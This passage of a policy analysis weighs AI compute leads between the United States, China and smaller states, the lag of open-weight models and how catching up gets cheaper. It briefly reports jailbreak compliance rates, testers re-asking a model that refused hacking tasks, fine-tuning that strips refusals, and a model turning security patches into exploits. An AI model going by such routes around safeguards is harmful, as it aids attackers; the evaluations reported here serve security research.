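The pace of progress may also depend on how fast compute grows rather than on how much a country has. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) links the growth of time horizons to the growth of compute. On that view, two countries whose compute grew equally fast could progress at the same pace, with one staying a fixed time behind. If compute tripled every year in both, a ninefold advantage would be worth two years. The actual gap is much shorter, which is another sign that Chinese developers are getting help from efficiency or from American work. However, the model assumes that compute is the bottleneck in research, and it would fail if AI systems could improve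 their own methods without many more chips.

### Can the leader afford to slow down?

Parrack argues that the compute advantage gives the United States room to "pace the frontier", which means deliberately doing AI research below its maximum speed while still putting AI to use. By Parrack's figures, a leading American laboratory could match the research compute of its Chinese counterpart with about 29 percent of its available compute. With 57 percent, it would have twice as much as its counterpart and, under the square-root rule, would still work about 1.4 times as fast. It could use the rest for safety and security.

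Slowing down might also lose less time than it seems. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back weeks or months, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of that delay. It would also give laboratories time to protect their models; otherwise, China could steal them and erase much of the American lead overnight.

Parrack considers three objections. One is that China might pool its compute while the United States could not, so an American company with less than a ninth of its country's compute would have less than all of China. But China could not use all its compute for research without giving up the use of AI elsewhere. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and China has one. Parrack calculates that if China used half its compute for research and the United States matched that amount, the Americans would have about 17 times as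 much left for other uses (8.5 units against 0.5). If four American companies each had to match China separately, the advantage would fall to 14 to 1. A joint project would pool its members' compute and need to match China only once, so this objection is much weaker against an allied project than against separate companies.

Export controls might also fail while the United States was going slowly. The forecasts for Huawei suggest that Chinese factories alone could not close the gap before 2028, but imports could narrow it sooner. Chan expects the controls to speed up China's own chip industry in the longer term, even as they slow its AI development now. The compute advantage is therefore a safer basis for a slowdown of months than for one of many years, unless the project can keep the controls in place.

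The remaining objection is that the United States might accidentally let China pull ahead. Parrack's figures are somewhat reassuring, because a laboratory with more compute should be able to recover. If it fell behind by three months of its rival's progress and then worked 1.9 times as fast as the rival, it would catch up in a little over three months. Even if the United States only drew level, it could run about nine times as many AI systems in its economy and military as China could.

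This objection seems the hardest to answer. The estimate of 1.9 assumes both sides have equally capable AI, but a rival that had pulled ahead would have better AI to do its research. If AI was already doing most of that research, the advantage could be large enough to outweigh the gap in chips. The United States might also notice the rival's lead too late, since CAISI's tests and DeepSeek's own differ by six months on where the same model stands.

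### Making the lead longer

Anthropic argued in May 2026 that it "may be possible to lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months if the United States and its allies closed the loopholes in chip controls and stopped Chinese developers from distilling American models. At METR's doubling time, a lead of that size would mean that the leader's models could do tasks 10 to 100 times as long as its rival's models could.

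Anthropic has a commercial interest in this policy, because both measures would hold back its Chinese competitors. The argument still has some support from executives at Chinese laboratories, who have named the shortage of chips as a chief constraint. But Washington has restricted exports of advanced chips since October 2022, and the gap on Epoch's index has not exceeded 14 months since 2023. A 24-month lead would be far longer than any the controls have achieved so far.

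A longer lead could also make China more dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development before the advantage became permanent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. That is reasonable as long as the rival's behavior stays the same, but a rival that expected to lose might act before the project used up its lead.

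### Whether China is racing

A narrow lead creates race pressure only if China wants to finish first badly enough to take risks. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. They want to use AI in manufacturing, health care, education and government services, and national programs such as AI Plus promote this. They also strongly emphasize robots, where China's factories give it an advantage.

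Alibaba, one of China's largest AI developers, plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. If China's government were determined to reach AGI first, it would probably have found its companies more money.

Anthropic disagrees and describes the Chinese Communist Party as highly motivated to make China the leading AI power. It cites tens of billions of dollars in state spending on AI and chips, and military purchases of commercial AI systems. Chan compares China's chip program to the Manhattan Project. The latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome export controls. DeepSeek and Alibaba also talk about building AGI. Moonshot made Kimi K3 almost twice as large as DeepSeek V4, which suggests it wants more than cheap, efficient models.

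Most of this evidence fits either view. China would need its own chips whether it wanted to put AI in every factory or build AGI, and a country can want to lead an industry without being willing to risk a disaster for it. Chinese laboratories appear to take fewer precautions. Anthropic notes that only 3 of 13 leading ones had published any safety test results as of 2025, and that one DeepSeek model obeyed 94 percent of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models. But the Chinese laboratories might be just as careless if they had no rival.

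A more serious weakness in Chan's case is that China's focus on efficiency and practical uses could mean either that it does not want AGI or that it does not yet have the resources to race for it. Chan himself attributes this focus partly to a shortage of chips and capital. DeepSeek and Alibaba can pursue AGI without the government sharing their goal, but they are short of compute. If an allied project convinced China's leaders that AGI was worth a race, Beijing could direct much more compute to these companies.

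## Estimating what smaller and sanctioned states could build alone

A joint project between the United States and China would start with about four and a half times as much AI compute as the rest of the world combined. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, leaving about 18 percent for all other countries.

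An outsider needs only enough chips, for long enough, to train one very capable model, so it does not have to match that total. Many of these states would be part of an allied project.

### What 20,000 chips could train

Suppose a state gathers 20,000 H100-equivalents and runs them for 180 days. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates an H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second when it works with 8-bit numbers. With the more precise 16-bit numbers that developers often use for training, the rate is half that, or about 9.9 × 10^14. Chips also spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so assume that they reach 40 percent of their rated speed. A day has 86,400 seconds, which gives:

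20,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 180 × 86,400 ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 operations

Many governments could afford a cluster a tenth the size of xAI's Colossus, the world's leading AI supercomputer in March 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) estimates that Colossus had 200,000 chips, which cost about $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts. The smaller cluster would cost roughly $700 million and use as much power as 25,000 households.

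The resulting run would be six times as large as GPT-4's and about a quarter as large as Grok 4's, the largest known run on Epoch AI's list, which took xAI about 5 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI also finds that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued after Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest run in December 2026 would take about 4.8 × 10^27 operations, 39 times as many as the state's run. The true figure could be several times lower, but enough chips for such a run exist. By Epoch AI's count, the largest AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, which could perform almost 7 × 10^27 operations in 180 days.

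By the same trend, the frontier passed 1.2 × 10^26 in August 2024, counting back from Grok 4, or in April 2024, counting forward from GPT-4. The state's run would therefore be about 27 to 31 months behind in compute.

Its model would still be better than a 2024 model because training methods have improved. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability halves about every eight months, or falls by a factor of 2.8 a year. Together with the fivefold growth in compute, this means the frontier advances as if compute were growing 14-fold a year.

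If the frontier has R times the outsider's compute and advances by a factor of g each year, the outsider is ln R / ln g years behind. With R = 39, that is 17 months if g = 14 and 27 months if g = 5. The 17-month figure is for a state that has the best current methods, and the 27-month figure is for a state whose methods are as far behind as its compute.

China provides a rough check on this formula. The formula predicts that a leading American laboratory's 3.5 to 1 compute advantage gives it a lead of six to nine months, close to the three to eight months that most tests show. The formula is therefore about right for a country with excellent researchers and access to American models, but it probably underestimates how far behind a country with neither would be.

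### Which input runs out first

Chips are the main obstacle for almost every state, and the US government largely controls who may buy the best ones. It has used that power even against friendly countries. Egan describes how the Biden administration capped chip exports to most of the world in January 2025, in a rule the Trump administration later withdrew. Under a two-power design like Plan A, which licenses all new chips, outsiders might have only the chips they already had.

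Sanctioned states would need to smuggle in chips. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025, with a median of 660,000. A cluster of 20,000 is 3 percent of that median, so Russia could plausibly assemble one. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that the United States has recently tightened its chip policy, which may be making smuggling harder.

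Electricity would not stop anyone from running 20,000 chips. It becomes a serious problem for the largest sites, which draw about a gigawatt, mostly because of the time involved. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a major data center takes about 22 months to go from approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany.

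These differences matter because the leading clusters keep growing. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued, a cluster planned to match today's largest would have about a fifth of the leader's performance by the time it opened in the Emirates, and about a twentieth if it were built in South Korea. A country could plan a bigger cluster, but it would need more power, and waiting for power is usually what causes the delay.

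Fewer states can afford to build alone as the scale rises. The chips and buildings at Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, cost about $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. Pilz and colleagues project that the leading system of 2030 would need $200 billion of hardware. The Gulf states might still pay for that, but most others would need private investors, who expect revenue from customers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data center with recent chips can earn nearly $200 million a month, and a government that reserves one for its own model gives up that income.

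A shortage of researchers is harder to measure. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers per person, according to Stanford HAI (2026), but neither has a frontier developer. A team that has trained large models before knows a great deal that it has never published. According to Epoch AI, a developer with little compute can catch up by improving its own algorithms and data faster than the leaders do, copying their innovations, or using distillation. Copying can bring a smaller state close to the frontier, but the state could overtake the project only by making better improvements of its own.

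Data is probably the weakest barrier. Any state can collect public text, and many can add material in their own languages. They lack the feedback that leading companies get from huge numbers of users, and a joint project could deny them the outputs of its best models.

A state with money but no chips could rent them. Epoch AI reports that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Renting could be much faster than building a data center, but the provider could end the lease. In a two-power project, the largest providers would be subject to the project's rules.

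### Chips a country hosts and chips it controls

A data center can be in one country, belong to a company from another and depend on a supplier in a third, so neither hosting the site nor being home to the company's headquarters is enough to give a government control. Liu and Turobov (2026) report in *AI supply chain country report* that companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four activities, and Vietnamese companies hold one position.

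Epoch AI lists Gemini 3 Pro as a British model because Google DeepMind, the United Kingdom's best-known AI developer, is based in London. But DeepMind belongs to Google, an American company, and the British government could not simply order DeepMind to train a national model on Google's chips.

Malaysia has a large AI data center but no developer of comparable importance, so the chips there mostly add to what foreign companies can do. The DayOne Nusajaya site in Johor Bahru is the fifth-largest AI data center by power that Epoch AI tracks, and the only one of the top five outside the United States.

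*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best overall figures, based on 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States. American companies operated 48 percent of these projects by investment, and 56 percent of those with a reported AI use. Companies from the host country operated only 19 percent of the AI projects by investment, and the researchers could not identify an operator for another 25 percent. The data stop in 2024 and use investment as a stand-in for compute, so the percentages are approximate.

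Even so, they greatly reduce the compute outsiders can count on. If the same proportions hold for the 18 percent of world compute outside the United States and China, local companies operate about 3.4 percent of the world's total, or about 8 percent if every project with an unknown operator is included. The two-power project would then have between 11 and 28 times as much compute as the outsiders, compared with four and a half times based on location alone.

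Buying chips outright only partly helps a state build AI alone. Projects that foreign governments support in their national interest, which Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", made up around 15 percent of its AI sales in 2025. Epoch AI notes that companies seem to own most of these projects. All of them will need replacement chips from abroad.

A desperate government could seize a foreign data center on its soil. It would get working chips, but lose the operator's engineers, software support and future deliveries. If the leading cluster kept growing 2.5-fold a year, as in the past, the seized cluster's size relative to it would fall to 40 percent of its starting value within a year, even if nothing broke. But a training run takes only about six months, so the threat of a cutoff is a good way to stop a state from keeping up for years but is less reliable for preventing a single run.

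### What each kind of state has

The United Arab Emirates is the strongest candidate on hardware. According to Egan, it can build quickly, plans a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, and reached an agreement in 2025 to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. That is 25 times the number in the example, and newer chips are more powerful than H100s. Saudi Arabia has announced three projects of at least a gigawatt each, totaling 3.5 gigawatts, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*.

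The Gulf states depend on American goodwill, and American companies such as OpenAI are due to use part of the Emirati computing capacity. Egan recommends that Washington give partners enough compute for less advanced systems while keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies. The Gulf states also have few researchers who have trained frontier models, and Abu Dhabi's Falcon models have been much weaker than the leading American and Chinese ones. Companies that moved there could bring experienced researchers.

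War is another risk. Iran's military has publicly threatened OpenAI's Stargate data center in the Emirates. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare ten countries as places to build, and the Emirates fall from first to sixth in their scenario where a long conflict delays construction by a year and raises its cost.

South Korea, France, the United Kingdom, Japan and India have more skills and fewer chips. The Korea Times (2026) reported that South Korea ranked third for notable AI models in Stanford's 2026 index, behind the United States with 50 and China with 30. Canada, France and the United Kingdom had one each. The ranking counts models and does not measure their quality. According to a chart by Poleg, the United States and China account for nearly all frontier training compute.

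South Korea is a major producer of the memory used in AI chips, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues knew of no major AI cluster operating there in June 2026. Japan supplies important chipmaking equipment and materials but has only a very small share of AI supercomputers. Neither country could quickly produce a competitive AI chip without foreign designs or factories.

France has Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of language models, and large building plans. Europe 2031 projects that France will have 37 percent of Europe's AI compute in 2031, or nearly eight gigawatts. For now, all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than the New Carlisle site alone. India has announced about five gigawatts, but announcements there are a poor guide to when data centers will start running. The American company Colt started operating a 100-megawatt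 data center in Mumbai six years after buying the land, while OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had its first 147 megawatts running in 13 months.

Russia has capable mathematicians and programmers, plenty of energy, and companies such as Sber and Yandex that train their own language models, but it cannot legally buy advanced AI chips. Iran and North Korea have the same problem, with much less money and fewer researchers. Public information about these states' computing clusters is poor, and Richardson and colleagues warn that some governments deliberately underreport sensitive computing projects. Any estimate of what these states could build depends partly on a guess about how many chips they can smuggle in.

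The position of smaller and sanctioned states also depends on China. If China were outside an allied project, it could rent compute to Russia or sell it Huawei chips. Russia would lose its most likely supplier if China instead joined a two-power project and kept its promises.

### Could they do it together?

A coalition would have much more compute than any single state. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute is about a third of China's total, which implies that China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If that was 10 percent of the world's total, the world had about 20 million. The 3.4 to 8 percent that outsiders may control would then be between 700,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

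If they used a quarter of this for one 180-day run, they could perform between 1 and 2.5 × 10^27 operations. By the earlier formula, that would put them 3 to 11 months behind, about as close as China is now. The run would require dozens of governments and companies to take chips from paying customers and connect clusters on several continents.

In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its plan for "AI gigafactories", large computing clusters with public support. A year later, Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that the Commission had still not issued the formal call for proposals and nobody had started building. Countries that have never shared an institution would probably take longer.

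The coalition's position may not improve much with time either. Europe 2031 forecasts that Europe will have about 5 percent of world compute in 2031 and that other countries outside the United States and China will have 11 percent. Their combined 16 percent would be slightly more than China's 15 percent but far less than America's share of almost 70 percent. These figures measure compute by power use, which overstates China's share because its chips are less efficient.

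The coalition's best asset would be its position in the chip supply chain. If it included Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, it could threaten to withhold chips and chipmaking machines from the two powers, though they could also cut it off. No other group of outsiders could make that threat. But, as Belfield noted, the East Asian members rely on American protection, and much of their chip production uses American designs and tools. Phillips-Robins and colleagues favor a coalition of democracies that includes the United States because, they argue, no democracy can build the world's AI infrastructure alone. Such a coalition could support an allied project, but it would not be an outside rival to a two-power one.

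### How far behind each group is

The table applies the formula to an assumed number of H100-equivalents for each group. The last column is a judgment that allows for weaker teams, scattered chips and the time it takes to organize.

| Group | Chips in one run | Months behind on compute | More likely, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE or Saudi Arabia, with American consent | 200,000 | 6 to 10 | 12 to 24 |
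| France, UK, South Korea, Japan or India | 50,000 | 12 to 20 | 12 to 24 |
| Russia | 20,000 | 17 to 27 | 24 to 36 |
| Iran or North Korea | 2,000 | 27 to 44 | Over 36 |
| A coalition of middle powers | 170,000 to 400,000 | 3 to 11 | 6 to 18, once organized |

The chip numbers are the weakest part of these estimates, and each tenfold error in them changes the result by 10 to 17 months. The ranges also apply only to models that a state trains itself. A state could get much closer to the frontier by adapting a published model, since Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the frontier by an average of four months in 2026.

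If Russia were 24 months behind, the project's models could do tasks about 100 times as long as Russia's could. Russia probably couldn't close that gap by cutting corners on safety. France or Japan could come closer, but neither is likely to risk a disaster just to beat the project. The most worrying of these states would be one that had a large stock of American chips and then turned hostile. A two-power project would therefore have good reason to track where the largest clusters are, even in friendly countries.

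## Judging how far open-weight models raise the floor

When a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone with enough chips to run the model can use it immediately. The best published model therefore sets a floor on the AI capability available to any outsider with those chips. Russia would probably need two to three years to match today's frontier with its own models, but in December 2026 it could download one that was only 93 days behind the frontier by Raschka's count.

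The floor cannot fall, because nobody can recall a published model. A company can withdraw a closed model. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two most capable models. Lawfare explains that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. They stayed offline for 18 days, according to the R Street Institute's *Model Panic*. Within days of the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. No government could have switched it off, because any business could download it and run it on its own hardware.

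A developer that publishes weights also gives up most of its other ways to prevent misuse. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) writes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or repair weak safeguards. The model may still refuse harmful requests, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn in *Beyond the Binary* that users can undo this by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. AISI's testers had little need for fine-tuning, because DeepSeek V4 Pro refused hacking tasks only occasionally, and when it did, they asked again.

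### How far behind the best published models are

On Epoch AI's general index, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months in October 2025 and four months between January and May 2026. The gap grew from about 7 points to 8, which *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls a slight widening. In hacking, AISI found that the gap narrowed. Open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind, while the two it tested in mid-2026 were 4 to 7 months behind.

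Other measurements fall in the same range. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated the lag from METR's data on the length of tasks that models can do.

| Ability | Evaluator | Months behind in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General | Epoch AI | 4, up from 3 in 2025 |
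| General (GLM-5.2 only) | CAISI | 6 |
| Long software tasks | Mozilla | 4.4 |
| Hacking | AISI | 4 to 7, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Hacking | Barry | 6 to 7 |
| Furniture assembly | Epoch AI | 7 |

The lag has no clear trend. Raschka's comparison puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind in early 2025, Kimi K3 95 days behind in the summer of 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind in November.

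Mozilla, which promotes open-source AI, found that the length of tasks open models could do was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates had continued, open models would have caught up in about 11 months. But METR's November estimate of the doubling time for AI models in general was 3.6 months, so the closed frontier has probably sped up since then.

### Why the real gap may be wider

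Open-weight models fall further behind closed models on long tasks than on short ones. AISI built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. It finished level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, although it was only four months behind on short hacking tasks. AISI treats the longer test as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and cannot tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep a plan going.

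Kimi K3 showed a similar weakness in British and American government tests of exploiting software flaws, where it beat GLM-5.2 but could not solve the most difficult levels. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why. A model that learns from another's answers could plausibly pick up common skills more easily than rare ones.

In Mozilla's figures, Kimi K3 nearly matched the best closed models at working in a computer terminal, scoring 88.3 points against 88.8. On professional work such as reports and analysis, it was 92 Elo points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which means Fable 5 would win about 63 percent of comparisons. When asked to find several facts scattered through a very long text, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41 percent and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 percent.

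Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark is a product of its era, so judging all models on one fixed set of benchmarks is a mistake. Once most models can pass an old test, its scores are very little help in telling which model is ahead. Benchmark comparisons also leave out unreleased models.

The scores may make open models look too weak because they don't account for the lower cost of each attempt. An attempt on AISI's simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 with either Claude model. An outsider with a small budget could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude. The extra attempts don't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step, but they could help a lot with tasks where one success in 70 is enough.

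### Who publishes, and why

Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models. Mozilla found that in August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, were open-weight, and that Chinese companies had built seven of them. The best American open-weight model is Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1. On December 3 it was 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

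Companies probably release open-weight models mainly to gain market share. A company whose model is a few months behind the best will find it hard to charge the same price, but it can attract many customers by letting them run the model themselves. Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2 as a model that no border could cut off, and the pitch was well timed because Anthropic's customers lost access to their models that week. The city government of Rio de Janeiro has built its own model on Alibaba's Qwen. Popular models also improve a company's reputation with investors. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, mentions a report that DeepSeek had just raised $15 billion.

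A shortage of chips gives an AI developer more reason to publish its model's weights. A July report, *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), links to a story about demand for Kimi K3 pushing Moonshot's processors to their limit. Once Moonshot published the weights, companies with more chips could run the model for customers. Fireworks, an American company that hosts open models, processes over 40 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Moonshot loses some revenue this way, but it could not have served all those customers itself.

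Publishing model weights also fits Chinese policy. In July, Xi Jinping said that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Tech Policy Press cautions that this was one line in a speech that set out four separate views on AI.

Most of these motives get weaker as a company catches up. A developer with the best model could charge for it, and would have less reason to give it away. Alibaba already offers some of its stronger models, including Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, only as a hosted service, according to Epoch AI's data. If Chinese companies reached the frontier, the floor might rise more slowly, but an allied project would then have competitors at the frontier, which is a much bigger problem.

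### Moves to restrict open release in 2026

The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that Chinese officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July to discuss limits on foreign access to China's best models. On October 16, two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned or restricted exports, and required companies to register before exporting them. According to Stan, the draft covers large models trained with more than 10^26 operations, models with more than 2 trillion parameters, and models that rank among the world's ten most capable.

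The ranking test could matter most. On September 1, open-weight models held fifth to eighth place on one widely used index, so a leading Chinese release could qualify even if it used relatively little compute.

For now, the draft makes publication easy. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, describes automatic licenses for open-source releases, which the commerce ministry expects to issue almost as soon as companies apply. The controls would not cover technology already public. DeepSeek and MiniMax have completed the registration and received permission to publish. Still, Beijing would know about each major release in advance and have a formal way to stop it, which would be useful if China ever joined a project that forbade publication.

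American measures have mostly concerned who uses Chinese models. The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have barred Americans from accessing the laboratories' technology without a license. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the department had not done so by mid-October 2026. In November, officials were discussing a milder idea, which *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) describes as a "name and shame" campaign. Companies such as Airbnb, which uses Qwen for customer service, would have to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI.

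None of this would remove the copies people abroad already have. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls work only at the right chokepoints, because a developer loses control of a model as soon as it publishes the weights. Discouraging Americans from using Chinese models could weaken Chinese developers' motive to release them for market share, but those developers would still have customers in the rest of the world.

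The United States has been even more lenient with American open-weight models. The White House's framework for testing models before release exempts them, at least at first, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). An article in Tech Policy Press opposes a ban on open models but argues that this exemption is a mistake, since developers should have to reduce a model's risks whether or not they publish it. The exemption is also an odd choice if the concern is the floor, because it skips the models whose problems can't be fixed after release.

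### What an outsider gains from the weights

Published weights save an outsider little computing. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5, which it published in January 2026. The cluster of 20,000 H100-equivalents that Russia might assemble could do that in eight or nine days. Newer models probably took more, but an outsider gains mainly from Moonshot's data, failed experiments and unpublished know-how, which chips alone could not have provided.

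The outsider can then train the model further for its own purposes, as Rio de Janeiro did. It can also use the model as a research assistant and generate as much training data as its chips allow. Anthropic added new defenses against distillation in October, according to Zhou, but no company can detect or block someone collecting outputs from a copy they run themselves.

Hacking ability may be the most immediate gain. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update. An outsider that cannot build a frontier model might use a tool like this to steal one.

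The outsider still lacks the means to make the next model. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data, so the outsider can modify a released model but cannot repeat the process that made it. To speed up its research, it would also need the chips to run many copies of the model at once. By the square-root rule derived earlier from Parrack's figures, a state with 20,000 H100-equivalents would do research about seven times more slowly than a developer with the 1.1 million in the largest AI data center. Even if the difference were much smaller, the state would start falling behind as soon as it downloaded the weights.

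Open-weight models help individuals less than states, though more than one might expect. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched frontier models released up to a year earlier. An agreement about large data centers would not cover the people running these smaller models.

### If the main publishers joined and stopped

An allied project would barely affect the floor. It could forbid Amazon, Google and OpenAI to release open-weight models, but Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek would keep releasing theirs, which are better. The project could slow the Chinese companies only indirectly, for example by making distillation harder.

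China could do more by itself. If Beijing stopped all its companies from publishing model weights while Amazon continued, the floor would stay where it was for about three months, because Amazon's Ergo was 84 days behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. The floor would then rise again at Amazon's pace, but its lag behind the frontier would have doubled from three months to six. One determined publisher is enough to keep the floor rising, even if its models aren't the best.

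A two-power project could include every leading publisher of open-weight models. The publishers left outside it would include France's Mistral, the developers of Abu Dhabi's Falcon models, and public efforts such as the Swiss consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code. If the best of them were 12 to 24 months behind the frontier and kept their present pace, they would need 9 to 21 months to produce anything better than Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the floor would not rise until they did.

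A country could save time by starting from Kimi's weights. With 50,000 H100-equivalents, it would have about 1/22 of the compute in the largest data center, so by the square-root rule it would work at a little over a fifth of the speed. It would need about 14 months to make the three months of progress that separate Kimi K3.1 Pro from the frontier. A coalition with 400,000 H100-equivalents could do it in about five months, if it could organize itself.

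The floor would probably take one to two years to get to the level the frontier had reached when the publishers stopped, compared with about three months in the allied case. That is a large advantage for the two-power project, but the project could lose it if developers who knew a ban was coming published their best models just before it took effect, which would leave the floor at a higher level. It could also lose the advantage because Plan A would publish almost everything about new training methods, and an outsider could apply those methods to old weights. The 14-month estimate would then be too long.

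### Whether the floor forces the project to hurry

Just Security argues that when innovation spreads through open weights, export controls can delay rivals but can no longer decide who leads in AI. If that is right, a project that counts on staying ahead is in serious trouble, because it may have to stop for a year to fix a safety problem while everyone in the world has a model that is a few months behind.

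Someone has to train each open-weight model before others can download it. In the allied case, the developers raising the floor are Chinese companies such as Moonshot, and their progress limits how long the project can pause whether or not they publish their weights. Publishing also gives followers such as Russia a model as capable as Moonshot's, but not Moonshot's pace of improvement. These followers could overtake the project only by improving the model faster than Moonshot does.

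Open weights might even slow the race. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, calls them "inherently decelerationist" because investors will put less money into frontier models if free copies soon follow. The International Center for Law & Economics replies that this misunderstands how markets create value. The evidence so far supports the Center. The largest cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, according to *The Epoch Brief*, even though open models were never far behind. OpenAI sells closed models, so it has an interest in the answer.

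Open-weight models that are a few months behind the project limit its monopoly, which people who worry about concentrated power may welcome. Other countries could use good models without the project's permission and would have less reason to build their own, which could reduce race pressure a little.

The case for hurrying is much stronger for defense. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. If the project pauses while the floor keeps rising, this time shrinks, and after a few months the attackers' tools are as good as the defenders'. A careful project would therefore have to hurry to strengthen computer security, and perhaps to prepare for biological attacks, even while it trained no new models. Such haste is much less dangerous than cutting corners in training,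 but a government under attack may not distinguish between the two.

The argument would change if a published model could do most AI research by itself. A lack of know-how would then no longer hold back an outsider with enough chips, because it wouldn't need researchers from Moonshot or anywhere else. Stopping publication before models reach that point therefore matters more for a two-power project than keeping the floor a particular number of months behind.

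## Estimating how quickly catching up gets cheaper

Better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, so developers much smaller than today's leaders will eventually be able to train a model as good as today's best. A joint project that wants to pause needs to know whether that will take one year or five, but nobody has measured well how fast the compute requirement is falling.

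Suppose the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of g each year. A training run that costs C today will then cost C / g^t after t years. If g is 3, a $1 billion run will cost about $333 million after one year and about $12 million after four. If g is 10, it will cost $100,000 after four years.

Chips get cheaper too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing as the year before. With a g of 3, that would cut the cost of the $1 billion run to about $4 million after four years. Russia would benefit less, because its main problem is that it cannot legally buy the chips.

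The formula also gives the time a project could stand still before an outsider caught up. If today's largest runs use R times as much compute as the outsider has, the outsider can match them with the same chips after ln R / ln g years. Here g covers only better methods, while the earlier formula for a state's lag also included growth in the frontier's compute. The table applies this to the state with 20,000 H100-equivalents, which has about 1/39 of the compute of the largest runs, and to a Chinese laboratory whose American counterpart has 3.5 times as much compute.

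| g | Months for the state to catch up | Months for the Chinese laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63 | 22 |
| 3 | 40 | 14 |
| 10 | 19 | 7 |
| 50 | 11 | 4 |

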